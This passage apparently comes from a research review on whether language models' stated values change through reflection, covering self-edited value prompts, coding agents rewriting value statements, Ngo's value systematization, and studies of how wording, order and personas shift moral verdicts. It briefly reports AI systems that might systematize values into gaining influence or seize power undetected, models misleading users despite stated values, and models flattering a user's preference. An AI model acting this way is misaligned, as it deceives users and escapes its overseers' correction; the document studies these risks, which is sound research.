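| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1's revisions made its answers worse more often than better by this test, usually because the older answer was shorter and more concrete. Most of the wins behind Opus's apparently good result came from comparing its first prompt with no prompt. The two Claude models had only six comparisons between later versions. Two favored the new prompt, two favored the old one, and two changed with the order. Across all five models, the first prompt beat the empty one in 9 of 16 comparisons, so writing a prompt was not reliably better than having none.

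Stroganov takes GPT-4o's result to mean that rewriting its statement of values did not change its answers. That may be right, but a judge who sees no difference and picks at random would choose the same answer in both orders about half the time. GPT-4o never did so in 20 attempts, so it must have chosen by position. The answers may have been equally good, or GPT-4o may be so sensitive to order that it can't recognize a better answer. Having another model judge the same pairs would help settle which explanation is right.

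Letting the earlier version judge the later one avoids Carlsmith's worry about brainwashing, but the test will miss any improvement that only the later version can identify. The test also measures which answer serves a request better, so it could miss a change in the model's values that doesn't affect how well it serves the request.

None of the models seems to have accounted for noise in its own tests. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes from the improvement runs and found no mention that a difference might be due to chance, and no case where a model repeated a test to check. So models may have adopted some revisions, and ended some runs, because a single conversation happened to go well or badly.

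Most importantly, the study measures what the models wrote about their values, not how they would act on them. A model can keep the word "honesty" in its prompt for 100 versions and still mislead a user. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models do not reliably act on their stated values, even when they reason explicitly.

### Coding agents that edit their values

All of Stroganov's runs began with an empty prompt, so they can't show whether models that start with different stated values would end up agreeing. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) varied the starting values, although for a very different purpose. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 5, worked in repeated sessions to improve a program that solves a set task. Each agent had a short statement of values to guide how it chose its next change.

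Four of the statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The one for "openness to change" favored bold new approaches, while its opposite, "conservation", favored reusing what had already worked. The other two were for self-enhancement and self-transcendence. One control group received no values, and another received irrelevant text of similar length.

While the statements stayed fixed, they affected the agents' work. Across six coding tasks, agents with the openness statement did better on average than those without values, and agents with the conservation statement did worse. The two groups also wrote different kinds of programs. On one task, every openness agent abandoned a column-by-column search that every conservation agent kept.

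In a follow-up experiment, the researchers let the agents edit their own statements. They tried this on only one task, a programming contest problem in which a program has two seconds of computing time per case to draw a polygon that meets certain constraints. They did ten runs of 15 sessions for each starting statement. The table shows the average final scores on hidden test cases.

| Starting statement | Agent could not edit it | Agent could edit it |
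|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

When agents could edit their values, the gap between the highest and lowest group averages shrank from about 60,400 points to 20,400. Openness agents did significantly worse (p = 0.009) and conservation agents did significantly better (p = 0.045). The other changes were not significant, and the average over all six groups hardly changed.

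The agents' scores became more similar, but this does not show that their values converged. Liang and colleagues did not measure how similar the revised statements were. From a preliminary reading, they report that most had become highly specific to the task and that the statements tended to grow to several times their original length. Two agents whose statements are full of advice about polygons may write similar programs even if their original values differed.

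The extra length may also have diluted the original message. In another experiment, the researchers reworded the openness statement in three ways: as rules, as outcomes and as character traits. All three versions were longer than the original and scored lower on average, two of them significantly. Longer versions of the conservation statement showed no clear pattern, so length alone can't explain the lower scores.

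The agents could also check their programs with a scorer during every session, which gave them a reason to move toward whatever scored well. A conservation agent that kept losing points could learn to take more risks. People with different moral views have no such score, so this result is weak evidence about whether reflection would make their views converge. Even with the scorer, the openness agents had the highest average at the end and the conservation agents had the lowest.

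### Value systematization

The coding agents' statements became longer and more specific, but some researchers expect reflection to simplify an AI system's values. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term for the process by which an agent comes to see its values as special cases of a simpler and more general value. His clearest example is utilitarianism, whose followers begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about total welfare. Ngo compares this to general relativity, which includes Newton's mechanics as a special case.

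He describes a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, which means keeping the values one already has. A small calculation shows how the end point depends on the balance between them. Suppose someone has made ten moral judgments. Five particular rules reproduce all ten, while one general value reproduces only eight. Let the cost of a set of values be

(judgments given up) + w × (number of values)

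where w is the weight she gives to simplicity. The five rules cost 5w and the general value costs 2 + w, so she should switch if w is greater than 0.5. Her ten judgments don't determine w, and Carlsmith thought that even full information would leave this choice open.

Ngo gives several reasons to expect AI systems to systematize their values. Training tends to favor simple solutions that also work in new cases, and developers often strengthen this tendency on purpose. If developers reward a system for describing its intentions accurately before it acts, it may come to favor intentions that are quick to explain and justify. Separate values also leave many questions open. Someone with separate rules against lying and hurting people has no procedure for cases where the rules conflict, and may not know what counts as a lie. They can use a more general value to settle both questions.

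Systematizing values could have good or bad results. An AI that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might systematize these values into a goal of gaining influence over people. An AI that values obedience and human morality might conclude that it should do what people would have wanted under idealized conditions, which is close to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Ngo worries that such changes would be hard to predict or detect, and that a system might make them only in an unfamiliar situation where it could seize power.

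He also sees reasons for doubt. Training usually changes a network gradually, which tends to preserve its existing values. AI systems can be larger than human brains and learn from more data, so they may have less need to simplify. People mostly systematize their moral values and rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food. He also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which a narrower value replaces a general one. For example, an AI that valued acquiring resources might come to value only money if money was the only resource available in later training. The coding agents' increasingly specific statements look more like concretization.

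### Why would anyone give up their values for a simpler one?

A commenter on Ngo's post objects that an agent has no reason to replace its values with an idea that summarizes them. If it cares about three things for their own sake, it can use the summary as a shortcut and still care about all three. For example, someone who loves Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy for their sake without coming to care about everyone. The commenter suspects that people come to value the summary for its own sake only because they forget why they were using it.

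Ngo replies that a new general idea often changes how we understand the particular ones. Before Darwin, people had a vague notion that animals were well fitted to their surroundings. When they learned about evolution, they saw that this notion had never been clear, so they revised it rather than just adding evolution to it. Likewise, Ngo thinks an agent that notices its values give no definite answer in some cases will want to repair them.

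The reader answers that people with conflicting rules hesitate and then follow whichever rule matters more to them in that case, so their values must already contain some way of weighing the two. Ngo rejects this picture because many people who live by moral rules would pull a lever to divert a trolley but would not push someone in front of it, and would also deny that using a lever instead of one's hands makes a moral difference.

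Ngo seems right that conflicts like this push people to revise their values, but the push is toward more definite values, which need not be simpler. Another commenter points out that someone can resolve a conflict between two rules by adding an exception, and that the rules chess experts follow become more detailed with experience. An agent that revised its values this way would end up with more of them. Ngo's case for simplicity therefore depends more on his arguments about training than on his argument about conflicts.

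In the experiments with editable prompts, the models rewrote the text while their weights stayed the same, so the training pressures that Ngo describes were absent. At most, these experiments can show whether a model simplifies its values when it thinks about them.

### Attempts to measure it

Ngo admitted his account was speculative. In *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization*, Tim Hua argued that models had become capable enough to study. He did not think value change was a real problem in current models, but he thought researchers could start developing ways to measure it. He proposed a project for the February to May 2026 round of SPAR, a program in which people new to research work with mentors. No results from the project seem to be public.

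The studies published since then give only indirect evidence. In Stroganov's experiment, Sonnet's eight-word prompt comes closest to systematization. The prompt grew from 269 words to 371, then shrank to 188, 73, 50 and 8. Sonnet's explanation was that "Instructions about how to implement values are overhead." Its tests showed no loss of ability. But the shorter prompt may leave more to the model's training, in which case shortening the text did not simplify the values.

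Of the six models, only the two from Anthropic tended to remove more values than they added. Grok, by contrast, turned a 78-word sentence into a 212-word list in one improvement run, adding values one or two at a time. GPT-5.1's happiness prompts grew to as many as 2,813 words, as the model kept adding permission for itself to feel glad, to stop or to like how it worked.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests whether models' values are already coherent by looking for cycles of preference. Someone who prefers two cakes to one, one cake to a pie, and the pie to two cakes has such a cycle, which no single ranking could produce. An earlier experiment had suggested that larger models have surprisingly coherent values, but *Incoherent Values?* concludes that models' values are not yet fully coherent, which leaves room for reflection to systematize them. Finding out whether it does would require running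 the test before and after a model had thought about its answers, to see whether the cycles disappeared.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) comes closer to such a before-and-after comparison. It used Schwartz's categories to compare models' values when they answered directly and when they reasoned step by step. Reasoning moved their values toward self-enhancement and conservation. It also made their values easier to predict from the conditions of the test, though this does not necessarily mean the values were fewer or simpler. Liang and colleagues noticed a similar lean toward conservation in value statements that an AI system drew up from research papers. The two results come from very different methods, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

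Hua has also tried to measure models' values directly. *brief explorations in llm value rankings* uses answers to 43,960 questions, each designed to set two values from a list of 3,302 against each other. He calculated each value's strength in each model, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. The strengths predicted which value would win on questions he had set aside, with 62% accuracy for o4-mini and 88% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. He described this as light exploration and said he was moving on to other work.

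The rankings do not test reflection, and they assume that a model's preferences contain no cycles and don't depend on context. But a similar method could measure systematization. Researchers could find the smallest set of values that predicts a model's choices with a given accuracy, let the model reflect, and then repeat the measurement on new questions. If the model had systematized its values, a smaller set should now predict its choices equally well. Because the size of the set could change by chance, researchers would need control runs in which the model is measured twice without reflecting.

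## Experiments that change only the order, wording or persona of the prompt

Rankings like Hua's assume that a model's preferences don't depend on context. Researchers can test this by asking the same moral question in different ways and counting how often the verdict changes. In the notation used earlier, they hold F and V fixed, change q, and see whether E changes. In most of these experiments, they ask for a single verdict, so the model reflects little or not at all before answering.

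### Retelling the same conflict

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 early-2025 posts from the Reddit forum they had used for their debates. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 11 altered versions of each. Three versions had surface edits, such as an extra sentence about the weather. Six added a cue meant to sway the verdict, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted." The other two retold the story without Reddit slang, one in the first person and one in the third. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and found that all kept the original conflict.

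Four models then gave one of five verdicts: the narrator was to blame, the other party was, both were, neither was, or more information was needed. The researchers compared each new verdict with the model's majority verdict over three runs of the original post. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed and the percentage of original posts on which the three runs did not all give the same verdict.

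| Model | Original runs not unanimous | Surface edits | Persuasive cues | Retelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 |

A remark about the weather probably does change a few verdicts, most clearly GPT-4.1's. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface edits as sampling variation, because it is about as large as the disagreement among the original runs. But the disagreement column counts posts where any of three runs gave a different verdict, while the surface-edit column compares a single new run with the majority. If a model gave an unusual verdict 3% of the time on every post, about 9% of posts would have at least one in three runs, but a new run would differ from the majority only about 3% of the time.

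The retellings had a much larger effect, which the researchers attribute to point of view. However, the original posts were already in the first person, and the first-person retelling still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person one. In one example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" ("AITA" is the forum's abbreviation for a ruder version of the question.) According to the published prompts, the researchers also changed the labels the models had to choose from to match each retelling. Much of the effect may therefore come from removing the forum's vocabulary. Some of the changes may even have been correct, since someone can be within her rights and still behave like a jerk.

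The persuasive cues sometimes backfired. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when the post ended with a question, but three blamed him when it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and Claude called him "paternalistic". Across all posts, a sentence of self-justification raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and reporting that other people disapproved raised it by 4.3 points. A good judge might give some weight to the opinions of people who know the couple, but the man's confidence afterwards doesn't change what he did.

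Verdicts changed more often on posts where the model was already unsure. To measure this, the researchers collected 15 answers to each of 200 original posts and calculated the normalized entropy

NE = −(1 / log 5) × Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers giving each of the five possible verdicts. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly. A split of ten answers to five gives about 0.4. At that level, the researchers' statistical model predicts that an altered version will change the verdict 35 to 55% of the time, depending on the language model, compared with 15 to 25% when entropy is near zero.

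### Verdict first or reasons first

The same study also changed the instructions but kept the posts the same. The standard prompt had the model choose a verdict and then explain it in one paragraph. A second version reversed that order. A third moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, and a fourth contained only the post. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that differed from those under the standard prompt, for 100 original posts.

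| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 11 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30 | 21 | 69 |

When a model explains first, its verdict can depend on the paragraph of reasoning it has already written. This is a very short form of reflection, so we can't assume that a change of verdict is a mistake. The models also blamed exactly one party less often when they explained first (67.2% of cases) than when they gave the verdict first (71.0%).

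With the instructions in the system prompt, that figure rose to 78.8%. Some of the difference may come from wording rather than position. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the instructions as identical in both places, but in their published prompts, the system prompt has shorter definitions of the verdicts. For example, the standard definition of "neither party is to blame" adds that nobody needs to be held accountable, and the shorter one leaves this out. The effect also varied by model, from 11% of Claude's verdicts to 39% of GPT-4.1's.

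The researchers conclude that the format of the prompt matters more than how the story is told, but their samples don't allow such a direct comparison. For the format tests, they sorted posts into four categories by GPT-4.1's verdict and chose equal numbers from each. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed only the other party, and these were by far the most stable. The format tests therefore included a larger share of posts whose verdicts change easily.

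The results without instructions need even more caution, because another model inferred the verdicts from free-form advice. On a small sample, it agreed with two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time, so it may have misread many answers. It was much better at telling whether an answer blamed the narrator at all. Over the whole format sample, removing the instructions changed the verdict from blaming the narrator to clearing them 775 times, and the reverse only 100 times. People who describe their problem to a chatbot are likely to get a more lenient response than people who ask it for a ruling.

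### Does reasoning make verdicts steadier?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason at length before answering: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking. These models' verdicts changed 19.4% of the time on the format sample, slightly less than the 22 to 28% for the other models between pairs of structured prompts. QwQ changed most often, at 22.9%, and o3-mini least often, at 17.2%. Because these are mostly different models from the first four, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

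Three of the four models show their reasoning, which gave the researchers 9,831 texts to examine. In 45.8% of them, the model checked its conclusion against the facts or considered another interpretation. A model's verdicts agreed across the three structured prompts 37.9% of the time when it checked its reasoning under all three, compared with 76.2% when it never checked.

When one model checked its reasoning about a post, the others did too 85.2% of the time, so difficult posts probably cause both the checking and the unstable verdicts. The results therefore don't show that checking makes judgment worse, but checking didn't remove the instability either. QwQ often wrote "but wait" and turned to another view without settling on a consistent answer. A person reading one of these texts could easily mistake the hesitation for careful thought, and couldn't tell that a slightly different prompt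 leads to a different verdict.

Results can also depend on whether the prompt asks for a rating, a choice or free text. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared all three using 5,144 situations and 35 model configurations. When a model had to choose between two values, it tended to choose the one it had rated higher in isolation, but its ratings were less closely related to the values it expressed spontaneously. All 17 configurations with usable data on choices chose differently when the position of the options changed. All 17 also preferred their own earlier answers to alternatives that the researchers had written. A model asked to reflect on its first answer may therefore favor that answer simply because it resembles what the model would write.

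### Which argument comes last

In a conversation, the order in which the user gives reasons can also vary. Suppose a user describes a dilemma, gives a reason for acting, reads the model's reply and then gives a reason against acting. In a second conversation, the user gives the same reasons in the opposite order. The model has both reasons by the end of each conversation, so we might expect the same advice.

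Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested this with four models: GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 200 dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, half of them everyday problems and half riskier situations that an AI agent might face. They presented the reasons in two orders, either in one message or across two. The simulated user favored the action, opposed it or gave no opinion. Later in the conversation, the user added a relevant fact, chatted about the weather or added nothing, and two further variants used capital letters. Testing every combination on all four models produced 48,000 conversations.

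Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the final advice on a scale from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). On a sample, its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time, while two human raters matched each other 94% of the time.

In the easiest test, talk about the weather didn't change the models' advice, while relevant facts usually did. For example, after a model advised a hotel guest to expose unethical practices at a resort, the guest mentioned having no wifi and only two hours left there. Such facts moved the average rating by up to 0.66 in the everyday dilemmas. Claude was less responsive, especially in the dilemmas about AI agents, where new reasons to act moved its rating by only 0.15. This could be rigidity or sensible caution about risky actions, and a test that measures only how far ratings move can't distinguish the two.

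The order of the two reasons mattered more. Reversing it switched the advice between acting and not acting in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons across two messages instead of one switched the advice in 10 to 24%. When the reasons came in separate messages, all four models leaned toward the more recent one, but within a single message the order had no significant effect on the average rating.

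Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, at a setting that makes answers nearly but not perfectly repeatable, so some of the switches may be sampling variation, but chance can't explain a consistent lean toward the last argument. A more charitable explanation is that someone who raises an objection after hearing advice may be signaling that the objection matters to her, and an adviser could reasonably respond to that. The researchers acknowledge that order can work as a hint, but a user who remembers things in a different order gives the same hint without meaning to.

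Explicit hints had a smaller average effect. Early in one version of the prompt, the user said "I think I should" take the action, and in the matching version, "I think I should not". GPT and both Gemini models moved toward the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2 to 6.5% of the scale, although the shift in a single case could reach 1.5 points. Claude showed no significant shift. The models that shifted more also used more language that justified the user's preference, such as language that helped the user act with a clear conscience. This is a concern for assisted reflection because the user gets back her own opinion with better arguments for it.

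The researchers compare a model whose verdict depends on order to one that calculates 3 + 1 as 4 but 1 + 3 as 5. The comparison is too strong for individual dilemmas, since a small influence can change the verdict in a close case without any error comparable to bad arithmetic. It fits the general pattern better, because hardly anyone would say, on reflection, that an argument deserves more weight for coming last.

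### Changing the wording and the circumstances

A prompt can also keep the basic choice but change how it describes the circumstances. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied this in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, using 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers wrote up to three variants of each dilemma, which emphasized the consequences, the victims' suffering or a personal relationship.

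They gave the dilemmas to 22 models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each version, they used three forms of the question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions, which makes 60 answers. They then calculated

shift = P(break the rule | variant) − P(break the rule | original)

where each P is an average over the three question forms and both orders. If a model breaks the rule in 12 of 60 answers to the original and 18 of 60 answers to the variant, the shift is 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points. This design largely removes the order of the options as an explanation.

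The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of any dilemma. The table uses the hostage story to illustrate the variants, but the shifts are averages over many dilemmas.

| Emphasis | Change to the hostage story | Average shift in people (points) | Average shift in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | The killing could also prevent further crimes by the gang | 8.3 | Largest |
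| Suffering | A recording carries the hostages' screams and pleas | 10.5 | Second |
| Relationship | The hostages are the reader's own family | 12.2 | Smallest |

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 points. Models that were strict about the original dilemmas shifted about as much as lenient ones, so a model's first answer doesn't help much to predict how far the circumstances will shift it.

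Models that agreed more with people on the original dilemmas didn't always shift more like them either. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the originals and OpenHermes, a small open model, on only 35%, but OpenHermes's shifts were closer to people's for two of the three variants. With just 20 dilemmas, though, chance can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.4, and most of the correlations in the paper's comparison of leading models are no higher. The survey is better evidence that people respond to all three kinds of detail than it is of how the models rank.

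### Which changes should a good judge ignore?

Sauter and Schirmer rightly don't consider every shift a failure. The variant about consequences adds that killing the leader could prevent further crimes. This gives a judge who cares about outcomes a new reason to act, so her verdict can reasonably change. The shift is therefore not a framing effect as defined earlier.

The screams are a more doubtful case. Anyone who reads that a gang is holding hostages can already guess that the hostages are terrified. If the judge learns nothing new from the recording, it should not change her verdict, though she might say it made her take seriously something she had only known in the abstract. Sobel's defense of idealization relies on a similar point. One way to find out is to ask the judge afterwards whether she would want the recording to count.

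The family variant turns on a moral question that people disagree about. Many think parents may do things for their own children that they may not do for strangers, while an impartial utilitarian thinks a stranger's life matters just as much. The standard suggested earlier was whether the person reflecting would regard the factor as irrelevant, so the answer differs between people and is unclear for a model with no settled view about family.

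Developers may have to decide how sensitive such a model should be to details in the prompt. Sauter and Schirmer found patterns of internal activity in Llama 3.1 8B that distinguish the variants from the originals. Strengthening a pattern made the model respond more to the corresponding kind of detail, and weakening it had the opposite effect. These changes lowered its scores on general tests by 1 to 3 percentage points. They suggest that a legal assistant might need to stick to rules, while a personal assistant might need to give weight to relationships. If developers can adjust this sensitivity, the model's verdict after reflection depends partly on the setting they choose.

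Researchers can separate the effect of loaded language from the effect of rewording in general by including plain paraphrases as a control. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, did this for moral, medical and legal decisions and for conflicts between social roles. In one example, a moderator must decide what to do about "a post with harmful ideology". In one rewording, this becomes "a post unsafe for people", and in another, "a contested idea raising an open debate". Other versions emphasize short-term or long-term results, or include a more vivid description of an option. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed, with the figure for plain paraphrases in parentheses.

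| Model | Value-laden wording | Short or long term | Vivid wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9 (18.0) | 30.2 (23.3) | 17.4 (18.5) |
| Mistral 7B | 36.3 (21.4) | 23.0 (15.9) | 8.6 (11.3) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 (21.5) | 37.9 (19.8) | 14.0 (14.0) |

The loaded versions changed 28.6% of decisions on average, but this overstates the effect of framing, since paraphrases alone changed 11 to 23%. Vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase. Value-laden wording roughly doubled the rate, although this comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers wrote each loaded version to favor the option the model had originally rejected, while a paraphrase favors neither option.

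They say the loaded versions preserve the facts, but that is doubtful for the moderator's post, because calling an ideology "harmful" makes a claim that calling it "contested" doesn't. A moderator who trusted the description of the ideology would have good reason to treat the two versions differently.

These are small models, but Hwang and colleagues report similar patterns in larger and commercial ones. They also found that several existing remedies, including instructions meant to make the model more objective, tended to make framing effects worse. An intervention that tied the model's internal activity to a stable set of values worked better.

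### Personas and points of view

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, used personas to study moral judgment in general rather than to simulate citizens. They took 131 disputes between friends, partners and relatives that had divided human readers, and created 500 personas that each combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B rated each dispute from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are to blame).

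Ideology and personality had the most consistent effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least, and authoritarian-right personas most. These differences broadly match psychological research on people, but the models may also be reproducing stereotypes.

Adding any persona also changed the result. GPT-4o's average rating was 2.86 without a persona, higher than with any group of personas, so every group made it harsher on the narrator. Llama and Qwen were harsher without a persona than with one. The effect of omitting the persona differs from model to model, so a prompt without one is not a neutral baseline that shows the model's judgment before any influence.

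The researchers then changed the viewpoint for 100 of the personas. One prompt began "Imagine that you are the narrator of the following moral dilemma", and the matching prompt told the model to imagine being the person on the other side. They also reversed the order of the two answers while keeping the persona as an outside judge. The table shows the average ratings.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
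|---|---|---|
| Outside judge | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Outside judge, answers reversed | 2.59 | 3.05 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Narrator's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

The simulated narrator and opponent each blame the other, as real people often do. Their ratings differ by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale, which is a large gap, but the model may simply be simulating both people accurately. This is appropriate for forecasting what the two would say, but it's a problem for finding what either would conclude after reflection, since people who reflect on a quarrel usually want to correct for being on one side of it. Researchers could let the simulated narrator and opponent reflect for several rounds and see whether their ratings move closer together.

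Reversing the order of the answers moved GPT-4o's average rating by 0.13 points, about as much as adding a persona did (0.14). Liu and colleagues call GPT-4o relatively robust to order. This may be right, but a small change in the average can hide larger changes in individual disputes that cancel out. If reversing the order raised the rating by one point in 40 disputes, lowered it by one point in 57 and left the other 34 unchanged, the average over all 131 would fall by 0.13.

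### Who wins a debate between personas

When two personas disagreed, the researchers had them debate for up to five turns. Most types of persona that reached agreement more often also gave up their original verdicts more readily. Personas low in openness and agreeableness reached agreement less often, but when they did, they more often kept their original verdict. The authoritarian personas took longer to reach agreement and appealed more to authority.

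This matters for proposals such as the simulated parliament that Muehlhauser and crazy88 discussed. If a few words in a delegate's description make her stubborn, her views will survive the discussion more often, even if her arguments are no better. A developer could leave such words out, but the delegates would then be less realistic, because real people differ in stubbornness.

The agents' confidence doesn't show which of them was right, because by the end of a debate the models gave a higher probability to whichever rating they chose, whether or not they had changed their minds. Appeals to emotion, authority and logic weakened as the debates went on. Liu and colleagues interpret this as more tempered argument, but since appeals to logic weakened too, the agents may just have had less to add.

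Reversing the order of the speakers had no significant effect on agreement or confidence, whereas order did matter in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's turn-by-turn debates. The difference may be because these agents had all given a verdict before the debate began. Giving a verdict first also made GPT-4.1 harder to sway in the earlier study.

### Prompts that rearrange a whole set of values

In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how prompts affect many values at once. They tried to change the value rankings of eight models from three families, using direct instructions, scoring rubrics, examples, scenarios, persuasive arguments and personas. Scenarios were the most effective. Larger models changed their rankings much more readily than smaller ones.

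The researchers were trying to move the rankings, and larger models may have shifted more because they are generally better at following instructions and picking up on what a situation calls for. The shifts don't necessarily mean that larger models have weaker values. They are more troubling for anyone who hopes to infer a model's reflected values from its answers, because the models that are best at simulating reflection may also be the easiest to steer toward a particular result.

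Tang and colleagues also found that some values, such as privacy and respect, tend to change together. A prompt intended to change one value may therefore also change values it doesn't mention.

The role a persona plays in the prompt can also change a model's answers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares four ways of asking 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The first prompt used only the local language. The second said that the user came from a certain country, the third told the model to answer as someone from there, and the fourth asked how people there would answer. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, but not always toward the answers people there actually gave. Taking account of a user's country,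 answering as a citizen and predicting public opinion are different tasks, so a researcher who treats them as interchangeable may get different values from the same model.

### Stable averages and unstable verdicts

Other research has found models' values to be fairly consistent. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) measured five broad values using two very different sets of prompts, one from psychology and one designed to provoke harmful answers. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.87 within each model. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) tested older models and found the same average ranking of values across prompts, though a model's answers about any one value were often inconsistent unless the prompt gave the model a personality. *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports that advanced models share a narrow "value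 core", which it attributes to training that makes models stable and controllable. However, it also argues that no fixed list of scores can describe a model's values.

These findings are consistent with the high rates of changed verdicts. Suppose a model faces 100 conflicts between honesty and kindness and chooses honesty in 70 of them. With a different prompt, it again chooses honesty in 70. Its average preference is the same, but the two sets of 70 may share as few as 40 conflicts, so the verdict may change in as many as 60 of the 100. A stable average is enough to show that a model generally favors honesty, but not to give someone a reliable verdict on a particular case, such as whether to tell her brother the truth about his business.

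### Are newer models steadier?

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models are less sensitive to the prompt. In Sauter and Schirmer's tests, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive to circumstances, while newer ones from Meta and DeepSeek were more sensitive. As the family example shows, less sensitivity isn't always an improvement. The recent models in Tennant and colleagues' study were unaffected by chat about the weather but still leaned toward the last argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the four, switched most often when the order changed, at a rate of 22.3%, but even the lowest rate was about 13%.

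We can't measure progress by comparing these rates with those from the Reddit posts, because the dilemmas, the possible answers and the definitions of a change all differ. In the Korean experiments, Jang and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol, which is newer than any model in these comparisons. The name attached to a statement strongly affected whether GPT-6 Sol agents accepted it, so newer models can still be very sensitive to details of the prompt. The result doesn't show whether they are more or less sensitive than older models.

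### From single verdicts to whole procedures

Reflection involves many judgments, and a prompt's effect on the first one may grow or fade. Suppose the wording of a question about assisted dying affects only the first verdict, and 60% of runs start in favor with one wording and 40% with another. If 10% of the runs on each side switch sides in every later round, the gap between the two wordings starts at 20 percentage points and shrinks by a fifth each round.

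In another case, 50% of runs start in favor under both wordings, but the wording stays in the prompt and has a small effect each time the model reconsiders. With one wording, 10% of opposing runs become supportive each round and 5% of supportive runs become opposed. With the other wording, these rates are reversed. The table shows the gap between the two wordings in percentage points.

| Rounds of reflection | Wording affects only the first verdict | Wording affects every later round |
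|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 26.8 |

A test of first verdicts would make the first process look unreliable and the second perfectly stable, when the opposite would be true after ten rounds. We can't tell from the large studies of single verdicts which pattern is more common, and even Tennant and colleagues' conversations last at most a few turns.

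Findings from longer procedures suggest that an early difference can either fade or persist. In the Korean discussions, early differences between rooms usually faded, but most agents kept their starting position when a one-line reminder stated which side they supported. An early difference may therefore last longer when a model's earlier answers stay in the prompt, as they usually do in studies of self-critique.

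## Telling noise, prompt effects and open moral questions apart

When a model's verdict changes with the prompt, there are four main explanations. The difference may be sampling variation. The question may be measuring something other than the model's values, such as a tendency to pick whichever option comes first. The model may have no settled values on the matter. Or it may have settled values that leave the question open, as a person's can when two commitments carry equal weight. A single changed verdict looks the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. More runs can address sampling variation, and a flawed question needs to be replaced with a better one. If the model has no settled values, we should trust it less, and if the question is open, someone has to decide what matters more.

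### One question in six versions

Suppose a patient has an inherited disease and wants to keep it secret from his adult daughter, who may have it too. A researcher asks a model whether the doctor should tell her (option A) or respect the father's wishes (option B). She combines each of three personas with both orders of the options, which makes six prompts, and runs each prompt 100 times. The invented results show the percentage of runs in which the model chose A.

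| Persona | A comes first | A comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Teacher | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Lawyer | 60 | 40 | 50 |

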